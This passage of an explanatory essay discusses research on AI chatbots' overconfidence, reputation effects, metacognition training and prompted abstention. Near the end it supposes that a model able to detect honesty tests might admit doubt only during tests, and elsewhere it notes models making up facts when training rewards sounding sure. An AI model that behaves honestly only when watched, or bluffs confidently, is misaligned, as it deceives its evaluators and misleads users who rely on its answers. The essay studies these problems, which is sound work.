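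People can also learn from how a task has just gone. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and others in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks. Someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically guess about 16 afterwards. The chatbots didn't adjust this way. In a game of identifying drawings, Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 out of 20 right, got fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14. The researchers collected their data over two years and published it in 2025, so newer models may do better.

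### A reputation that lasts

People remember who misled them, but a chatbot usually begins a conversation with no record of the people it has misled. Its users may remember, as the players did after Marvin was confidently wrong, but the company that made it bears the loss of trust. The company can retrain the model, but it has little reason to do so if users don't notice the errors, or if they complain more about refusals.

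Researchers have run experiments that let models build a history with one another, mostly to study cooperation. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), the RepuNet system collected information about each model's behavior and passed it on to the others. The models formed closer ties with partners who had good reputations and dropped those with bad ones, which kept cooperation from collapsing. *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation was significantly less effective at producing cooperation than having the same models play each other repeatedly. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

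*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. After each game, the players learned who had been on which side and wrote notes about one another. Each player could read its own notes before the next game, so a player could start that game with a reputation.

These experiments study cooperation, trust and deception but don't test whether a reputation makes a model admit ignorance. A model can cooperate reliably and still make up facts. The models in *CoopEval* often expressed uncertainty when they had information about reputations, but they were uncertain about what the other players intended. To study admitted ignorance, researchers could have models answer factual questions for one another, keep a public record of each model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and see whether the models abstained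 more as their records grew.

Even if they did, the lesson might not last. The players in Avalon relied on written notes to remember the past, and without the notes they would start afresh. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so what the model learns remains after the conversation ends.

It is also unclear whether having a reputation to protect would make a language model more honest. In Backus and Little's model, the consultant guesses because she wants to look competent. A language model without that motive has one less reason to bluff, although training on raters' choices can produce the same behaviour.

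### Does the learner have to care?

Suppose a resident gives a visitor the wrong bus time and later hears that he was stranded. She wants people to believe her, and she understands that this happened because he relied on her. The next time someone asks when the pharmacy closes, she may check first, even though nobody has ever blamed her for giving a wrong closing time. A model in training only gets a low score for a wrong answer. On one view, the model can't learn from the score what the resident learned, because it has no interest in being believed and no information about why the score was low.

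The opposing view is that a well-chosen score, applied to enough different questions, would have the same effect. Cash and Oppenheimer, who worked together on the chatbot study, lean toward different views. Cash wondered whether there is "something special about the way that humans learn and communicate". Oppenheimer thought a chatbot might do better with "thousands or millions of trials".

Moran and Whiting mainly blame the scores developers now use, which give a hedge no more credit than a confident error. Kumaran similarly suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious without tying that caution to accuracy. Neither study tested this by changing how models were trained.

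In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested more directly what a score can teach. They trained ten fairly small models to predict the probability they would assign to the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, estimates read from the models' internal activity had a correlation of 0.73, even on topics left out of the training.

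On many questions the models were mainly predicting how consistently they would choose the same answer, although the result looks like successful generalisation. Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the favoured option is right. If that option is wrong, the model's accuracy is only 0.01, but its estimate will still tend to be high.

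The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions similar to those they had trained on. So on new subjects, training on the score taught them to detect when their answers were inconsistent, but not when they were consistently wrong.

People can also make this mistake when they care about being right and understand the rules. The students who named Sydney as the capital of Australia knew the rules and stood to lose money if they were wrong. Steyvers and Peters point to Asher Koriat's theory that people feel certain when the same answer keeps coming to mind. If he is right, people and trained models rely on a similar cue, and a popular misconception will mislead both.

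Training people to judge their confidence doesn't always carry over to new tasks either. The intelligence analysts presumably cared about being right, and their course explained the purpose of each exercise, but they became more cautious overall, which made some of their judgments worse. Models have a similar limit. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on other subjects raised the score for separating right from wrong answers from 0.67 to 0.75 on medical questions, but only from 0.55 to 0.58 on legal ones. Steyvers and Peters add that learning to rate confidence in single answers didn't help a model pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and learning the second task didn't help with the first.

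Wanting to be believed is also different from understanding the harm an error can do. Someone who only wants to be believed can still bluff when nobody will check. Understanding the harm helps more with new cases, because the speaker knows which errors matter most. A model might learn about the harm from text without caring what anyone thinks of it. Experiments haven't yet compared models that get the same penalties with and without an explanation of the harm, so they don't show how much understanding it adds.

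### Telling a test from ordinary life

If people guess more in exams than elsewhere, as Kalai and colleagues claim, they must be able to tell which situation they are in. A model would also have to recognise its situation and then adjust how much confidence it requires before answering.

Models can make that adjustment when the prompt makes the situation clear. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without the option to abstain and then with it. The second prompt included a warning that some questions might have no right answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

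| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| May abstain, with a warning | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence had been low in the first round. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. To test whether confidence was causing these decisions, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity linked to confidence in another model, Gemma 3. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it.

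The table also shows that GPT-4o's caution led to 22.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 33.7 fewer right ones. Under the scoring rule used for exams, that raises the score only if a wrong answer loses at least about one and a half times as many points as a right one earns. The warning was also misleading, because every question had a right answer.

A person who understands what is at stake wouldn't need carefully chosen instructions, but models can depend heavily on how a prompt describes the situation. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and used the one that worked best. In the later study of stated confidence, models also abstained less when the prompt didn't urge caution.

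In ordinary life, nobody states a threshold or an error penalty. Someone who asks how much weight a lift can carry expects the listener to see why a guess would be dangerous. A model may be able to infer this from the request, but it won't learn to act on that inference if training grades every question the same way. Developers could penalize more harmful errors more heavily, without stating the penalties in the prompt, and then test whether the model avoids guessing on new kinds of dangerous questions.

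A model that can tell when someone is testing its honesty could learn to admit doubt only during tests, as a pupil may be modest only in front of a strict teacher. To prevent this, developers would need to reward careful answers to realistic requests as well as to obvious test questions.

### Where models have the advantage

Models can get far more practice than people. Participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training made 2,200 probability judgments, while Yax and colleagues used about 100,000 questions in some of their training runs. A developer can repeat the exercise with millions more and give an exact score each time, which is far more feedback than any doctor gets on her diagnoses.

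Models may also gain more from the practice than people do. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback can improve people's calibration, but they found no evidence that it improves their resolution, which matters more for deciding when to abstain. They suggest that fixed features of the human mind may limit how much people can improve. Training can improve both calibration and resolution in models.

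A model also has no classmates to impress and, as far as anyone can tell, feels no shame when it says "I don't know". Its training can still give it habits that look like pride if raters prefer answers that sound sure. Children begin to monitor their knowledge before they worry about looking clever, and they can't choose when that worry starts. A model's developers can decide when training begins to reward approval, and whether approval should affect the model's stated confidence at all.
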